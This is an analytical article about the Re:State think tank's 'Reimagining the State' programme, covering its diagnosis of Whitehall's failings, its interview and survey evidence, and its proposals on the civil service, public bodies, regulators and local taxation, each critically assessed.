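# "Reimagining the State": the Reform (now Re:State) think tank's programme on the British state

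## The programme and its argument about why Whitehall underperforms

"Reimagining the State" is a research programme on how the United Kingdom is governed, run by Re:State, a London think tank called Reform until May 2025. The think tank has no connection with Reform UK, Nigel Farage's political party. The programme's researchers argue that the British state keeps too much power at the centre, draws its senior people from too narrow a pool and puts procedure ahead of results. They have applied this argument to the civil service, local government and the National Health Service (NHS), and more recently to government technology and AI.

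### The think tank and its money

Nick Herbert, later a Conservative MP, and Andrew Haldenby founded Reform in 2001. It became a registered charity in 2004, and Charlotte Pickles has directed it since April 2019. Pickles previously advised Iain Duncan Smith when he was Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, according to the government's biographical page *Charlotte Pickles*. On Smart Thinking, a website that gathers think tanks' reports, Re:State describes itself as "strictly non-party" and cites its cross-party advisory board.

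The think tank's old name, Reform, became a nuisance once the Brexit Party decided to call itself Reform UK. The think tank, a charity, objected in November 2020, but the Electoral Commission approved the party's new name two months later. Markson reported in *Ex-cab sec and politicians share ideas to reform the state* (2025) that members of the public then wrote to the think tank by mistake, offering to stand in elections for the party or asking about donations to it. The think tank changed its name to Re:State on 19 May 2025.

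Re:State is a small organisation. Re:State Trust's *Financial Statements* (2024) record an income of £503,984, all listed under "events, sponsorship and donations", and an average of ten employees. The charity made a loss of £104,355 that year, which the trustees blamed on the July general election because it disrupted sponsored events, so those events clearly matter a good deal to the budget. The trustees gave £29,999. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Re:State Trust* also lists £12,000 from government contracts in 2024. It puts donations at zero, which is hard to reconcile with the trustees' gifts unless the charity files them under another heading.

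Companies contribute mainly by sponsoring events, but neither record gives their names or their share of the total. This matters more for some of the programme's work, such as Re:State's advice to government on technology, because the accounts don't show whether any sponsor sells technology. Who Funds You?, a project that grades think tanks on openness about donors, gave Reform a B in November 2022.

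"Reimagining the State" succeeded an earlier programme, "The Resilient State", which Reform began in October 2020. The Whitehall strand was publishing by September 2022. The local government strand launched later, "just over a year ago" according to the trustees in July 2025. In the health strand, the think tank proposed scrapping NHS England, the body that ran the health service at a distance from ministers, and giving budgets to elected mayors. Neither the trustees' account of 2024 nor the 2025 essay collection has a separate heading for welfare, although Pickles once advised a minister on it.

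### How the parts of Whitehall relate

Whitehall, a street in London, is shorthand for the central government departments and the officials who run them. A minister, usually a secretary of state, heads each department and answers to Parliament for it. Beneath the minister, a permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, manages the staff and normally stays on when the government changes. Three bodies make up the centre of government and direct the rest: the Prime Minister's office at No 10; the Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments and looks after the civil service; and the Treasury, which, under the Chancellor, controls the money.

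In practice the centre's control over departments is uneven. Darren Jones, who was Chief Secretary to the Treasury and then to the Prime Minister between 2024 and 2026, described this in *Remaking the state* (2026), his speech at Re:State's annual conference. When he was at the Treasury, departments repeatedly asked him to approve spending above their limits. But he found that permanent secretaries had set many of the performance targets for top civil servants without involving the secretaries of state whose priorities the targets were meant to serve.

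### The three biases

Reform set out its diagnosis in a September 2022 essay, "Reimagining Whitehall". In the essay's summary, carried by Wired-Gov (*Reimagining Whitehall*, 2022), Reform argues that three biases explain both why Whitehall has tended to underperform and why efforts to reform it have so often stalled. These biases lead central government, and the key people in it, to hoard power, behave bureaucratically and drift towards a single shared mindset.

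James Sweetland, then a senior researcher at Reform, defined the three more fully in a June 2023 PoliticsHome article, *Fundamental changes are still needed to deliver an effective Civil Service*. Power-hoarding is the tendency to micromanage and to try to do everything from the centre. The single mindset covers groupthink, people who reason alike and a narrow range of skills. The bureaucratic bias is an obsession with process over outcomes, a deep aversion to risk and too little strategic thinking.

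The 2022 essay concludes from this that a successful reform has to address every part of the system and "wholly reimagine Whitehall". The existence of three biases does not by itself support that conclusion, because unrelated biases could be tackled one at a time. Piecemeal reform fails only if the biases reinforce one another, so that the two left alone undo whatever a minister does about the third.

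Sweetland supplies one such link. He argues that passing decisions to local government would free the centre to work on long-term threats, so hoarding power is part of the reason that strategic thinking is scarce. Other links are easy to imagine. A centre that insists on approving local spending creates more process, because it needs business cases and officials to read them. Promotion then goes to people who are good at business cases, and they will probably think the next problem needs one too. This loop is plausible, but a stronger claim would need evidence, for instance that departments with more outside recruits impose fewer checks.

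### A worked example: the Declaration on Government Reform

In his article, Sweetland also tried to apply the framework to a real plan, the Declaration on Government Reform, which Michael Gove, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, published in June 2021. According to Policy Exchange's *Reform of Government*, every permanent secretary and Cabinet minister signed it, and after a year the government had completed eight of its 30 priority actions. Urban and Thomas (2022) had already called for further and faster change in *Anything to declare?*, a progress report for the Institute for Government think tank. Sweetland's "acid test", however, was whether the Declaration had changed Whitehall's underlying behaviour, not how many actions had been completed.

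He found mixed progress on power-hoarding. The government had agreed "trailblazer" deals that passed new powers to some regions, but the Treasury had placed spending controls on the department responsible for local government. All capital spending on devolution (money for lasting assets such as roads and buildings) now needed the Chancellor's approval.

He was more optimistic about the single mindset. Whitehall had opened more senior posts to outside competition and set up a Central Digital and Data Office to bring in technical expertise. At the Treasury's new campus in Darlington, in north-east England, 69 per cent of staff were new to the civil service. But he thought "the usual cadre of policy experts" still dominated.

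Sweetland found the Declaration weakest on the bureaucratic bias. It contains a promise to "encourage considered risk taking", but he saw none of the structural changes that would make risk-taking likely, and the phrase "long-term" does not appear in it. He gave credit to the Evaluation Task Force, a joint Treasury and Cabinet Office unit that assesses whether government projects work, but doubted that it could change the culture alone.

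This evidence is of very uneven quality. The Treasury control is a rule with consequences, and it is what one would expect if the centre hoards power. The Darlington figure is weaker. It counts people new to the civil service, who may not think differently from existing staff, and as Sweetland acknowledges, the Treasury had announced the campus before the Declaration existed. The missing phrase is weaker still, because it shows only how a document was worded, and Sweetland had set out to test behaviour.

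Sweetland also judges progress loosely. He treats good news as only a start and bad news as confirmation of his argument, and he never says what result would have been good enough. He briefly mentions a simpler reason for slow progress: Gove lost the job in a reshuffle soon after publishing the plan, and five ministers for the Cabinet Office had served in the two years since.

### From Whitehall to the whole state

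By 2025 the argument extended beyond Whitehall. Re:State marked its change of name with *Re:Think*, a collection of short essays by Ainsley, Beacon and colleagues. Pickles opens it by quoting William Beveridge, whose 1942 report shaped the British welfare state. Beveridge said that a revolutionary moment is "a time for revolutions, not for patching".

Pickles argues that Britain once followed this advice but has since forgotten it. Within a few years the country built the NHS, a full social security system, hundreds of thousands of council homes and entire new towns. She thinks that settlement no longer fits the world around it, yet governments kept patching it through the financial crash, Brexit, the pandemic and war in Europe. Public spending is now near a peacetime record, but the public is still dissatisfied. The planning process for the Lower Thames Crossing, a proposed road tunnel east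 of London, ran to 360,000 pages and cost about £300 million. Public debt is around 100 per cent of national income, and Pickles cites an official forecast that it will pass 300 per cent by 2070, noting that the forecast assumes further economic shocks.

Few readers will conclude that the state works well, but the comparison with the 1940s casts doubt on the 2022 diagnosis that patching is to blame. Re:State often stresses how old Whitehall's habits are. *How to fix a problem like Whitehall*, a Re:State post launching a plan for government, quotes Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, as saying that Whitehall's structures "would be familiar to Gladstone", the Victorian prime minister. Yet much the same Whitehall built the welfare state that Pickles admires, largely by drawing power to the centre. A trait present during both the triumph and the decline cannot alone explain the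 difference. Perhaps the biases grew worse after the war, but somebody would need to show when and why.

Pickles also quotes Franklin Roosevelt's advice to try a method and, if it fails, try another. That approach is closer to piecemeal reform than to remaking everything at once.

Nineteen outside contributors joined Pickles and three of her colleagues. Gove and two other prominent Conservatives, the former Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude and the former West Midlands mayor Andy Street, wrote essays. Labour contributors included Keir Starmer's former director of policy Claire Ainsley, the MP Chris Curtis, and Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester. Burnham was prime minister by July 2026, and Civil Service World's *No.10 North 'must disrupt if it is to add value'* (2026) reported that Re:State was then advising on how his new "nerve centre" should work.

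The dissatisfaction crosses party lines, but there is less agreement about its cause. Street wants to remove "the dead hand of Whitehall", which restates the complaint about power-hoarding. Mike Bracken, who founded the Government Digital Service, sees the rivalry between departments as a symptom of a lack of "system thinking". Sedwill's essay is harder to reconcile with the programme's argument. He sees no shortage of ideas, and thinks that reform has lacked "sustained political will, coherent leadership and a clear strategy". If he is right, the main failing is at the top, and a determined government could make a lot of progress before changing anyone's mindset.

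### Does the argument explain failure or rename it?

An essay can organise scattered complaints and propose a common cause, but showing how widespread the biases are, or how much failure they cause, requires cases the essayist did not choose, including successes. Flinders (2024), in *Power with Purpose*, shares Reform's doubts about further centralisation and its preference for systemic thinking, but wants reformers to learn from projects that worked as well as from past failures. One success, mentioned in Ainsley's essay, is the Covid-19 vaccine programme. Government ran it from the centre, which is some evidence against a theory that blames centralisation, but also put an outside investor, Kate Bingham, in charge of securing the vaccines, which fits the theory well.

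The argument also risks being circular. If the evidence for a bureaucratic bias is that officials attend to process, the bias only names that behaviour and doesn't explain it. In *The human handbrake*, published by the think tank Demos, Gandon makes the related complaint that people invoke "culture" as a diagnosis of Whitehall and then move on. A bias can explain officials' behaviour only if it predicts something that is not already part of its definition.

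Jones's speech contains two tests of this kind. If the centre hoards power, its headcount should not fall when it gives powers away. Jones asked whether headcount in London had fallen as powers passed to combined authorities, the groups of councils that run many English city regions, and learned that it had risen. That fits the theory, but he gave no figures, and Whitehall may have grown for other reasons.

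The second test gives the opposite result. If officials are attached to process, departments freed from a central check should create their own. Jones feared this would happen when he launched Project RESET, which raised the amounts that departments could spend without central approval. One checkpoint, for commercial contracts, had been handling around 120 cases a quarter, about half of which needed a Cabinet Office minister's approval. That number fell to zero simply because the checkpoint was abolished. The more useful evidence is Jones's report that departments did not recreate the checks internally, "albeit after some nudging". A fairly narrow change of rules therefore seems to have changed behaviour, which counts against the claim that only wholesale reform works. However, Jones was a departing minister describing his own scheme about three months after it took effect.

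Other people look at the same symptoms and find different causes:

- **Leadership and turnover.** Hannah White, chief executive of the Institute for Government, holds that ministers "do have the levers they need" if they can keep pulling them. Her colleagues Keenan and Durrant, in *After a good start, Darren Jones needs to set out his plan*, say that most earlier reformers lost their efforts to daily politics and the churn of ministers.
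- **The Treasury.** Richards, Coyle and colleagues (2020), in *Cummings and Gove cannot reform Whitehall without reforming the Treasury*, put the main obstacle in one institution.
- **Old ideas.** An essay in the New Statesman (2026), drawing on a report for the Future Governance Forum think tank, describes a state that centralised power while "entangling itself in process". That could be Reform's own wording, but the essay traces the trouble to ideas that once solved problems and that governments have pursued for too long.
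- **The reformers.** *How to reform the civil service*, a guide meant to help people planning serious reform think about why their plans might fail, repeats Adam Smith's warning about politicians who end up taken in by their own plausible schemes. It also asks leaders to understand why resistance to change is there.

Evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If turnover is the cause, reforms should last under a minister who stays. If the Treasury is the cause, departments should behave differently once they need its approval less, which is roughly what Jones says happened. Sweetland's best evidence, the control on capital spending, supports the Treasury explanation as much as his own.

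There is little dispute about the symptoms. The Bennett School (2023), a public policy school at Cambridge, found "a remarkable consensus" among former practitioners, think tanks and academics that inertia was unacceptable. Reform needed evidence about the causes, so it asked officials, first in interviews for *Breaking down the barriers* (2023) and later in surveys. The paper lists "departmental fiefdoms" and a weak executive centre among the obstacles to reform. Both are hard to reconcile with the idea that the centre hoards power, unless the departments are hoarding it, from No 10 as much as from local councils.

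## What officials told the programme, and its proposals for the civil service

For *Breaking down the barriers*, Pickles and Sweetland interviewed 27 people with direct experience of reform programmes, according to Reform's summary. They were former ministers, permanent secretaries, other senior officials, advisers and Cabinet secretaries (the Cabinet secretary is the country's most senior civil servant).

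### Why the centre cannot make departments change

All the interviewees in *Eyerolls, avoiding the phone and docs in the bin* (Markson, 2023) agreed that reform across Whitehall lasts only if the centre starts and drives it. But they also said the centre can do little when one of Whitehall's more than 20 main departments ignores it. One former permanent secretary said that ambitious officials want "complete control up to the edge of your boundary" and no responsibility for anything beyond it. Another said that officials are loyal first to their department and only "quite a long way second" to the government of the day.

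Open defiance is rare, but interviewees repeatedly mentioned eye-rolling. One said the Treasury probably won't oppose a Cabinet Office reform but may not give it any priority. A former adviser recalled receiving a document about a reform agenda and hearing the permanent secretary say "just bin it immediately".

When Sedwill, who wrote the paper's preface, was permanent secretary at the Home Office, a casual remark could start work that he didn't know he had commissioned. But as Cabinet secretary, he said, "I could barely find a lever that was connected to anything". This is better evidence than most of the quotations because he did both jobs, so his ability can't explain the difference. John Manzoni, a former chief executive of the civil service, made a similar point to MPs in 2018. *Why is Whitehall so hard to reform?* (Warner, Richards and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as saying that when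 Whitehall's delegated model fails, "you have absolutely no levers to fix it".

The civil service's chief operating officer, then Alex Chisholm, was responsible for reform but had even less standing than the Cabinet secretary. A former senior official told Reform that permanent secretaries would accept questions from the Cabinet secretary but hated them from the chief operating officer. A former political adviser said that permanent secretaries asked themselves whether to take his call at all. Another adviser put this down to snobbery about operational jobs.

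Ministers do no better, with the partial exception of Francis Maude, who brought more professional finance, legal, commercial and human resources staff into government as minister for the Cabinet Office. One former permanent secretary said that most civil servants "cordially loathed" him, partly because of his success, but that "he did achieve outcomes". Some departments were still able to refuse his changes because he had no authority over their secretaries of state.

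Reform treats Maude as an exception, and concludes that ministers should permit and endorse reform but leave the work to officials. The interviews also support a different reading, close to the view that political leadership, more than culture, decides whether reform works. Maude was close to the Prime Minister and the Chancellor, and an interviewee quoted in the BBC's *'Eye rolling' civil service leaders block reform, report says* said that reform happens if No 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury all want it, and fails if any one of them does not. On that account, Maude succeeded because he had the support of all three, which his successors mostly lacked.

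### The replies

The government answered that its reform programme was "driving progress across all departments", and cited £8 billion of investment in new technology and 12,000 jobs moved out of London. Neither figure has much to do with the complaint that permanent secretaries do not cooperate with the centre.

Amy Leversidge of the FDA, the union for senior and middle managers, told the BBC that too often "we see knee-jerk reactions dressed up as reform programmes". She also called the civil service's pay structure "broken" and described pay as one of the biggest levers that departments have. If she is right about the reforms, officials who roll their eyes at them may be showing good judgement. The interviews can't settle this, because Reform collected reactions to reforms without checking whether the reforms deserved them. To find out, someone would have to study the documents that departments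 binned and consider what would have happened if they had read them.

Many of the interviewees had led reforms, which gives them an obvious motive to blame resistance. The most convincing testimony therefore comes from those who admitted to resisting, such as the permanent secretary who "tended to switch off" when colleagues discussed the latest effort. Warner and colleagues thought the "weighty list of interviewees" made a mostly familiar diagnosis more credible, but complained that in the wider debate, reformers in Whitehall rarely hear from people who run services. They cited a prison cost-cutting programme that an official efficiency group held up as a model although measurable performance in prisons had collapsed.

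Reform's companion study, *Civil Unrest* (2023), records the experiences of rank-and-file officials in their own words and warns that they are not a representative sample. One of them called the civil service "almost adversarial to questions".

### The Alternative People Survey

Interviews show how a problem works, but not how common it is. The Cabinet Office surveys all civil servants every year, but Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026) complains that the Cabinet Office asks only the questions it chooses. Re:State and the trade magazine Civil Service World therefore launched an Alternative People Survey in 2025, and repeated it in 2026 with the policy and polling consultancy Public First.

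Civil servants chose whether to take part in the Alternative People Survey. Civil Service World's *Alternative People Survey 2026 launches* (2026) said that responses would be anonymous and that the form took less than ten minutes, and Re:State's *Launching the Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026) linked to it. The survey received 1,265 responses in 2025 and 1,747 in 2026.

The 2025 form had 24 questions on talent and performance management, departmental performance, procurement, and technology and AI. Most were statements to agree or disagree with. Officials knew their department's priorities but doubted that it had the capability to deliver them, as Markson (2025) reported in *The Alternative People Survey*. City AM's *What do civil servants really think about the state?* reported that only 12 per cent of those who had worked on procurement thought the civil service bought goods and services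 effectively. Poor performance was among the most frequent topics in the free comments, according to Civil Service World's *What do officials make of performance management in the civil service*. In 2026 Re:State repeated several questions and added new ones.

| Share of respondents who… | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| use AI at work | 30% | 82% |
| have the data and technology they need | 48% | 69% |
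| feel encouraged to look for savings | 37% | 52% |
| say their department encourages and rewards innovation | 24% | about 34% |
| have a good line manager | 63% | 68% |
| think the civil service manages poor performance well | 8% | 7% |

Re:State's *The Alternative People Survey 2026* describes the civil service as "better equipped but not better managed". In the survey, 63 per cent said managers have an incentive to move poor performers to another team instead of dealing with them, and 55 per cent knew of cases where someone should have taken disciplinary action but nobody did. Managers mostly blame the process. Only 11 per cent of them found it straightforward and efficient, and a third felt their training supported them.

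Respondents were similarly critical of promotion. Only 16 per cent thought that internal promotions go to the right candidate, and 56 per cent disagreed that talented people rise to the top, compared with 55 per cent in an earlier survey by Civil Service World and Reform. The earlier survey's breakdown by grade shows that criticism came from senior as well as junior staff. Senior civil servants were the most likely to believe that talented people rise, perhaps because they had been promoted themselves, but they were also the most likely to deny that the service manages poor performance well, at 91 per cent.

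Re:State reports that most AI use now happens on government systems, and that 62 per cent of users rely only on tools their employer provides, up from 41 per cent. The other 38 per cent use outside tools at least some of the time, down from the 59 per cent that Hill (2026) gives for 2025 in *Why we need a Scaling State*. But the share of respondents who use AI has risen from 30 to 82 per cent, so the share of all respondents who use outside tools has risen from about 18 to about 31 per cent. The risk of officials putting government work into public chatbots has therefore probably grown.

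### How far to trust the numbers

In a random sample of 1,747 people, a figure near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points either way, at 95 per cent confidence. The margin would be about 2.8 points for the 1,265 responses in 2025, and about 3.6 points for a change between the two years. The rise in AI use is far larger than that, the five-point rise for line managers is somewhat larger, and the fall from 8 to 7 per cent could be due to chance.

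However, neither sample was random, and the formula does not account for bias in who chose to answer. Roughly one civil servant in 300 responded in 2026. Officials who are angry about idle colleagues are more likely to spend ten minutes on a form about them, and readers of a civil service trade magazine may differ from other officials, such as prison officers. Re:State published a breakdown of its respondents by job and background, which can show whether too few junior staff took part, but not whether those who did were unusually fed up.

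*Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (Hill, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought poor performance was badly managed. If people with that opinion were three times as likely as everyone else to answer, the true figure would be about 50 per cent. That much bias is quite possible when so few people respond. But for most civil servants to think poor performance is well managed, the people who think so would have to be about a thirteenth as likely to answer as their colleagues, which is hard to believe. The complaint is therefore probably widespread, though the true figure may be well below 76 per cent.

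The changes over time are more reliable than the figures for either year, provided that similar people answered both times. For AI use to have stayed flat, users' likelihood of answering, relative to non-users, would have had to rise about tenfold from 2025. If the 2026 respondents had simply been more cheerful, their opinion of performance management should have improved along with everything else, but it did not.

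People tend to agree with statements in surveys. When Re:State asked in 2025 whether "processes get in the way of me performing my job", 70 per cent agreed, which is probably a little too high. The statement on poor performance was positive, so the same tendency would have raised the 8 per cent who agreed with it.

The government's own survey, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, is far larger, with 343,961 responses, 59 per cent of the civil service. For each headline measure, the Cabinet Office calculates a score for each of 102 organisations and reports the median, so a small agency counts as much as a huge department. The results are less negative. The index of staff engagement was 65 per cent, as Dunton (2026) reported in *People Survey 2025*, and the score for satisfaction with pay and benefits was 43 per cent, up three points. The two surveys do not contradict each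 other, because a person can like the job and still think that the service promotes the wrong people.

The two surveys can be compared more directly on AI. In autumn 2025, 27 per cent of staff told the Cabinet Office that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. In Re:State's 2026 survey, 83 per cent of people who used AI, or about 68 per cent of all respondents, said it saved them time. Some of the gap must come from the months between the surveys, and some from Re:State's lower threshold, since saving five minutes would count. The rest may come from differences in who answered. More than half of civil servants work in operational delivery, for example in prisons and Jobcentres, while Re:State set out to reach people working in Whitehall.

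Officials gave more positive answers to a broader question in a poll from outside the programme. YouGov's *Civil servants* (2025) found that 55 per cent of officials at middle-management grades and above thought the Whitehall civil service was working well, and 35 per cent thought it was working badly. The poll had only 101 respondents, so these figures could easily be out by ten percentage points.

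Voluntary exit schemes pay staff to leave. Among Re:State's respondents whose department had run one, 28 per cent said that the leavers were high performers and 7 per cent that they were poor ones. These are opinions about colleagues, and another 26 per cent said that the leavers were average, so Re:State overstates its case when it describes the schemes as "keeping most of the worst". *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Institute for Government, is a useful check because it relies mainly on staff records. The Institute also warns that the schemes risk losing high performers, and wants the government to remove low performers instead.

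According to the Institute, the number of officials in Grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service, has risen by 132 per cent since 2010, partly because departments have offered promotions to make up for years of pay restraint. Using promotions to raise pay may help explain why few people think the best candidate gets promoted. Re:State says less about this possible cause, which lends some support to Leversidge's argument about pay.

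### From findings to draft documents

In May 2026 Re:State argued that reform also stalls because think tanks recommend new codes or policies without writing them, and busy ministers and reluctant officials never will. Its "Plan for government" programme therefore produces documents that a government could adopt as they stand. This removes one excuse for delay but does less about the obstacle the interviewees described, since a permanent secretary can bin a finished policy as easily as a proposal.

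The think tank has an audience for its proposals. Antonia Romeo, who became Cabinet secretary in early 2026, is reviewing the civil service. In November the Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* (2026) called for urgent reform to follow her warning of a "burning platform".

The Civil Service Code sets the values and standards for all civil servants. *A new civil service code* (Feeney, Pickles and Hill, 2026) proposes keeping its existing duties, such as objectivity and impartiality, and adding four values: excellence, openness, ownership and courage. Hill describes this as a move from a "passive" culture of legal and ethical obligations to an "active" one that puts the public good first. The supporting evidence comes from the 2025 survey, in which only 24 per cent said their department rewarded innovation, and from interviewees' accounts of caution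 and groupthink.

One objection to changing the Code is that the survey's innovation figure rose by about ten points in a year under the old one, so something else can evidently raise it. Feeney and colleagues accept that many complaints about Whitehall come from its structure, and present the Code as a place to start. A more serious objection is that it is unclear what "courage" and "the public good" mean for an official who thinks a minister is wrong. Civil servants serve the government of the day, and an official could use a strong sense of the public good to justify obstruction. Ministers could also rewrite the Code to suit themselves. When Reform UK floated vague changes to it in 2025, the Institute for Government called them "concerning". Re:State has at least published a full text for people to debate, and according to Hill, Romeo has already promised to refresh the Code.

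**Performance management.** The draft policy of September 2026 has the firmest evidence of the three, because much of it comes from documents. Re:State obtained departments' own policies through freedom of information requests and published the details alongside *A New Civil Service Performance Management Policy* (2026). *How to make the civil service high-performing* (Feeney, 2026) reports that four departments, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, give their staff no performance ratings. The Department for Work and Pensions sets no individual goals. Hill adds that when Re:State studied the subject in 2024, most departments did not track how many staff they had marked as underperforming, and those that recorded dismissals for poor performance dismissed fewer than one official in 200 a year. That figure excludes people who resign first, but it fits what the survey respondents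 said.

Under the policy, Whitehall would work like this:

- Every official below permanent secretary would have measurable objectives, a provisional rating at mid-year and a final one at the annual review. Frontline roles such as prison officers would keep separate arrangements.
- The four ratings would run from "Exceptional" to "Not Meeting Expectations". The lowest would lead to a formal improvement plan, and the highest to consideration for promotion.
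- Managers would receive training, and a new unit in each department would help them with improvement plans.
- Managers would also identify the lowest-performing 10 per cent of their staff.

Few managers think the present process works, so the training and the units address a real problem. The 10 per cent rule is harder to defend. Feeney presents it as a check that managers are rating people honestly, but it would also produce a list of candidates for compulsory redundancy, which he says may include many people who are meeting expectations. A manager with ten good staff would still have to name one of them. Staff who know this may compete with colleagues they ought to help.

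Another problem is that the reward for excellence is a chance of promotion, which could feed the grade inflation that the Institute describes. The policy also stops just below permanent secretaries, whom the interviewees blamed most for blocking reform. Darren Jones criticised how senior officials' targets were set, but that is separate from this policy.

**The mid-career fast stream.** The Fast Stream trains graduates for senior jobs. Re:State's *A Mid-Career Fast Stream* describes a two-year version for 50 people who already have careers elsewhere, with senior mentors and a training curriculum. They would start on £90,000 and take a deputy director role after two years, as Dunton (2026) reported in *Think tank sets out vision for new ‘Mid-Career Fast Stream’*. Deputy director is the lowest rank of the senior civil service. The Cabinet Office was already considering its own mid-career route.

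The scheme draws on Reform's 2024 finding of a "missing middle", meaning that Whitehall struggles to attract very talented people in mid-career. The interviews also support the scheme. Former permanent secretaries wanted more leaders with outside experience, because people who have spent their whole career in one place rarely want to change it. But they advised newcomers to start at the rank just below permanent secretary and "learn what planet you've landed on". Recruits to this scheme would therefore need years and several promotions to reach the jobs where the interviewees thought outsiders would make a difference.

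Readers who commented on *Your country needs you*, Re:State's public case for the scheme, raised two objections. One was that Re:State assumes Whitehall needs better generalists, when moving generalists around every few years may itself be the problem. The other was that outsiders would take scarce deputy director posts and damage morale among staff hoping for promotion. With 50 places, this second effect would be small at first, but only 16 per cent of the workforce trust internal promotion as it is. The scheme's small size would also let the Cabinet Office compare the 50 entrants with officials promoted from within at the same time, and find out whether outside experience makes the difference the former permanent secretaries expect.

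## Public data and comparisons: the centre, public bodies and local delivery

Several of Re:State's papers rely on figures that anyone can check rather than on interviews and surveys. These figures cover how much public bodies spend, how many regulators there are and how much tax other countries raise locally. They are mostly sound, but they are far from enough to justify the reforms that Re:State wants.

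### Public bodies

A public body, or quango, does government work at some distance from ministers. *Quangocracy* (King and Semark, 2025) estimates that such bodies account for about 60 per cent of day-to-day government spending. *Ministers urged to get a grip on ‘opaque’ public bodies* (Dunton, 2025) reports that they spend more than £350 billion a year and employ more than 390,000 people. King and Semark found through freedom of information requests that around 250 officials in departments oversee these bodies, a job that Whitehall calls sponsorship.

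That is about £1.4 billion and 1,560 staff for each sponsoring official. King wrote on the website ConservativeHome that the Ministry of Defence and the Ministry of Justice each had fewer than ten people in their central sponsorship teams, although their public bodies make nuclear warheads and run the courts. One chief executive said the department had always signed off the body's budget at a "very junior level".

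The 60 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. According to the Cabinet Office's *ALB Landscape Analysis 2023/24* (2025), the government budgeted £370 billion for 304 public bodies, of which £175 billion went to NHS England. Without NHS England, the share of day-to-day spending would be nearer 30 per cent. The bodies also passed on £268 billion in grants to other organisations. Much of the spending King attributes to "largely anonymous" bureaucrats is therefore funding for the health service, though this does not show that 250 sponsors are enough.

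King and Semark proposed testing whether each public body's work requires political impartiality and whether it requires independence from ministers. They identified 100 bodies that the government could close, merge, turn into specialist units or set up again on different terms. NHS England, National Highways and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) would fail the test. They also proposed that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examine any plan for a new body, and that senior sponsors hold at least the rank of deputy director. The government replied that departments and Parliament already hold public bodies to account, which King and Semark had disputed.

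Neither test covers how well a body does its job. The Institute for Government has proposed rival tests that cover effectiveness and cost as well as independence. The DVLA fails Reform's test because issuing driving licences needs no protection from ministers, but it could pass the Institute's if a separate agency does the work better than a department would.

King and Semark point to failures at the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services, and at HS2 Ltd, the company building a high-speed railway. But departments fail too, so a fairer test would compare similar work inside and outside departments, or well-supervised bodies with neglected ones. The data on sponsorship teams would be a reasonable starting point for the second comparison.

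### Regulators

In *Over ruled*, Berman (2026) counts more than 100 statutory regulators in the UK and finds that no institution manages them as a system. Governments tend to create a regulator after each new failure, so responsibilities overlap and businesses face duplicate requirements. Ministers occasionally merge or abolish a few, but nothing stops the number from growing again. Berman proposes a Regulation Unit in the Cabinet Office to oversee the creation, merger and abolition of regulators, much stronger tests for creating new ones, and a rolling programme of sector reviews.

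The number of regulators means little by itself, since a country with nuclear power stations, airlines and dentists might need 100 of them. Better evidence would be the number of firms that answer to two regulators for the same thing, and what that costs them. The finding that no one is in charge is more useful because it helps explain why earlier culls did not last.

But King's account gives a good reason to doubt the remedy. The Cabinet Office already has tests for new public bodies. Senior officials told Reform that these were "completely meaningless", because civil servants often fit them around a decision that ministers have already taken. One had "never been aware" of a body that reached the approval stage and failed. Officials in a Regulation Unit would face the same pressure from ministers. In the week that Reform published *Quangocracy*, Angela Rayner, then deputy prime minister,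 agreed to create a construction regulator in response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. A Cabinet Office official would probably not have stopped her. The rolling reviews are more promising, since they don't require anyone to refuse a minister during a crisis.

*The Law of Rule*, a companion paper on regulation, contains an awkward passage for the programme. According to Markson (2026), in *Regulation ‘too often the default response’ to policy problems, report warns*, Re:State argues there that Whitehall's reputation for being slow and process-driven is the opposite of the truth when it comes to developing policy. It is plausible that Whitehall decides hastily and then delivers slowly, but that is a different diagnosis from a general attachment to process.

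### Which taxes would move

*Taxing for take-off* (Walker, Ganesharatnam and Kaye, 2026) reports that local and regional governments collect 5.8 per cent of taxes in the UK, the lowest share in the G7. The share is 20.4 per cent in France, 36 per cent in Japan and 45.7 per cent in the United States.

The size of the gap depends on the definition. ICAEW's *Fabian Society argues in favour of fiscal devolution* (2023) puts the share of tax that local and regional governments control at 5 per cent in the UK, 13 per cent in France and 31 per cent in Germany. On that measure France is much closer to Britain. A local government can receive a tax without having any say over its rate, as Walker and colleagues propose for England, at least at first.

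England's strategic authorities are regional bodies that bring councils together, usually under an elected mayor. The most established ones receive an "integrated settlement", a single grant from Whitehall that replaces many smaller ones. Walker and colleagues would replace this grant with 2.5p in the pound from the 20p basic rate of income tax. Somebody with £20,000 of income taxed at the basic rate would still pay £4,000, but £500 of it would go to the strategic authority where they live. They would also let all mayoral authorities keep all growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property.

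Walker and colleagues estimate that every established authority would get more from income tax than from its present settlement. But Sandford noted in the magazine The MJ that the Treasury intended its own reform to be fiscally neutral, moving existing revenue around without adding any. Giving the mayors more would therefore mean giving somebody else less, unless the mayors also took over more of Whitehall's work.

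Walker and colleagues would add an equalisation mechanism to protect poorer areas, moving money towards places with smaller tax bases and less potential to grow. They also want it to reward strong performance, which conflicts with that aim. Suppose two areas each start with £500 million, and revenue grows by 4 per cent a year in one and 2 per cent in the other. After ten years the first has about £740 million and the second about £610 million. If the Treasury closes half of that £130 million gap, it also removes half of the first area's reward for growing faster. Growth also depends partly on which industries an area happens to have, so the reward isn't all earned.

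### What other countries can show

The comparison with other countries shows that a rich country can raise much of its tax locally, so Britain's arrangements are a choice, but it does not show that Britain would grow faster under different ones. The United States and Japan both raise a large share of tax below national level, yet the United States has grown well while Japan has grown slowly for most of the past three decades. The G7 has only seven members, and they differ in size, history, industry and constitution. Cause may also run the other way, since prosperous regions have more reason to demand control of their own taxes.

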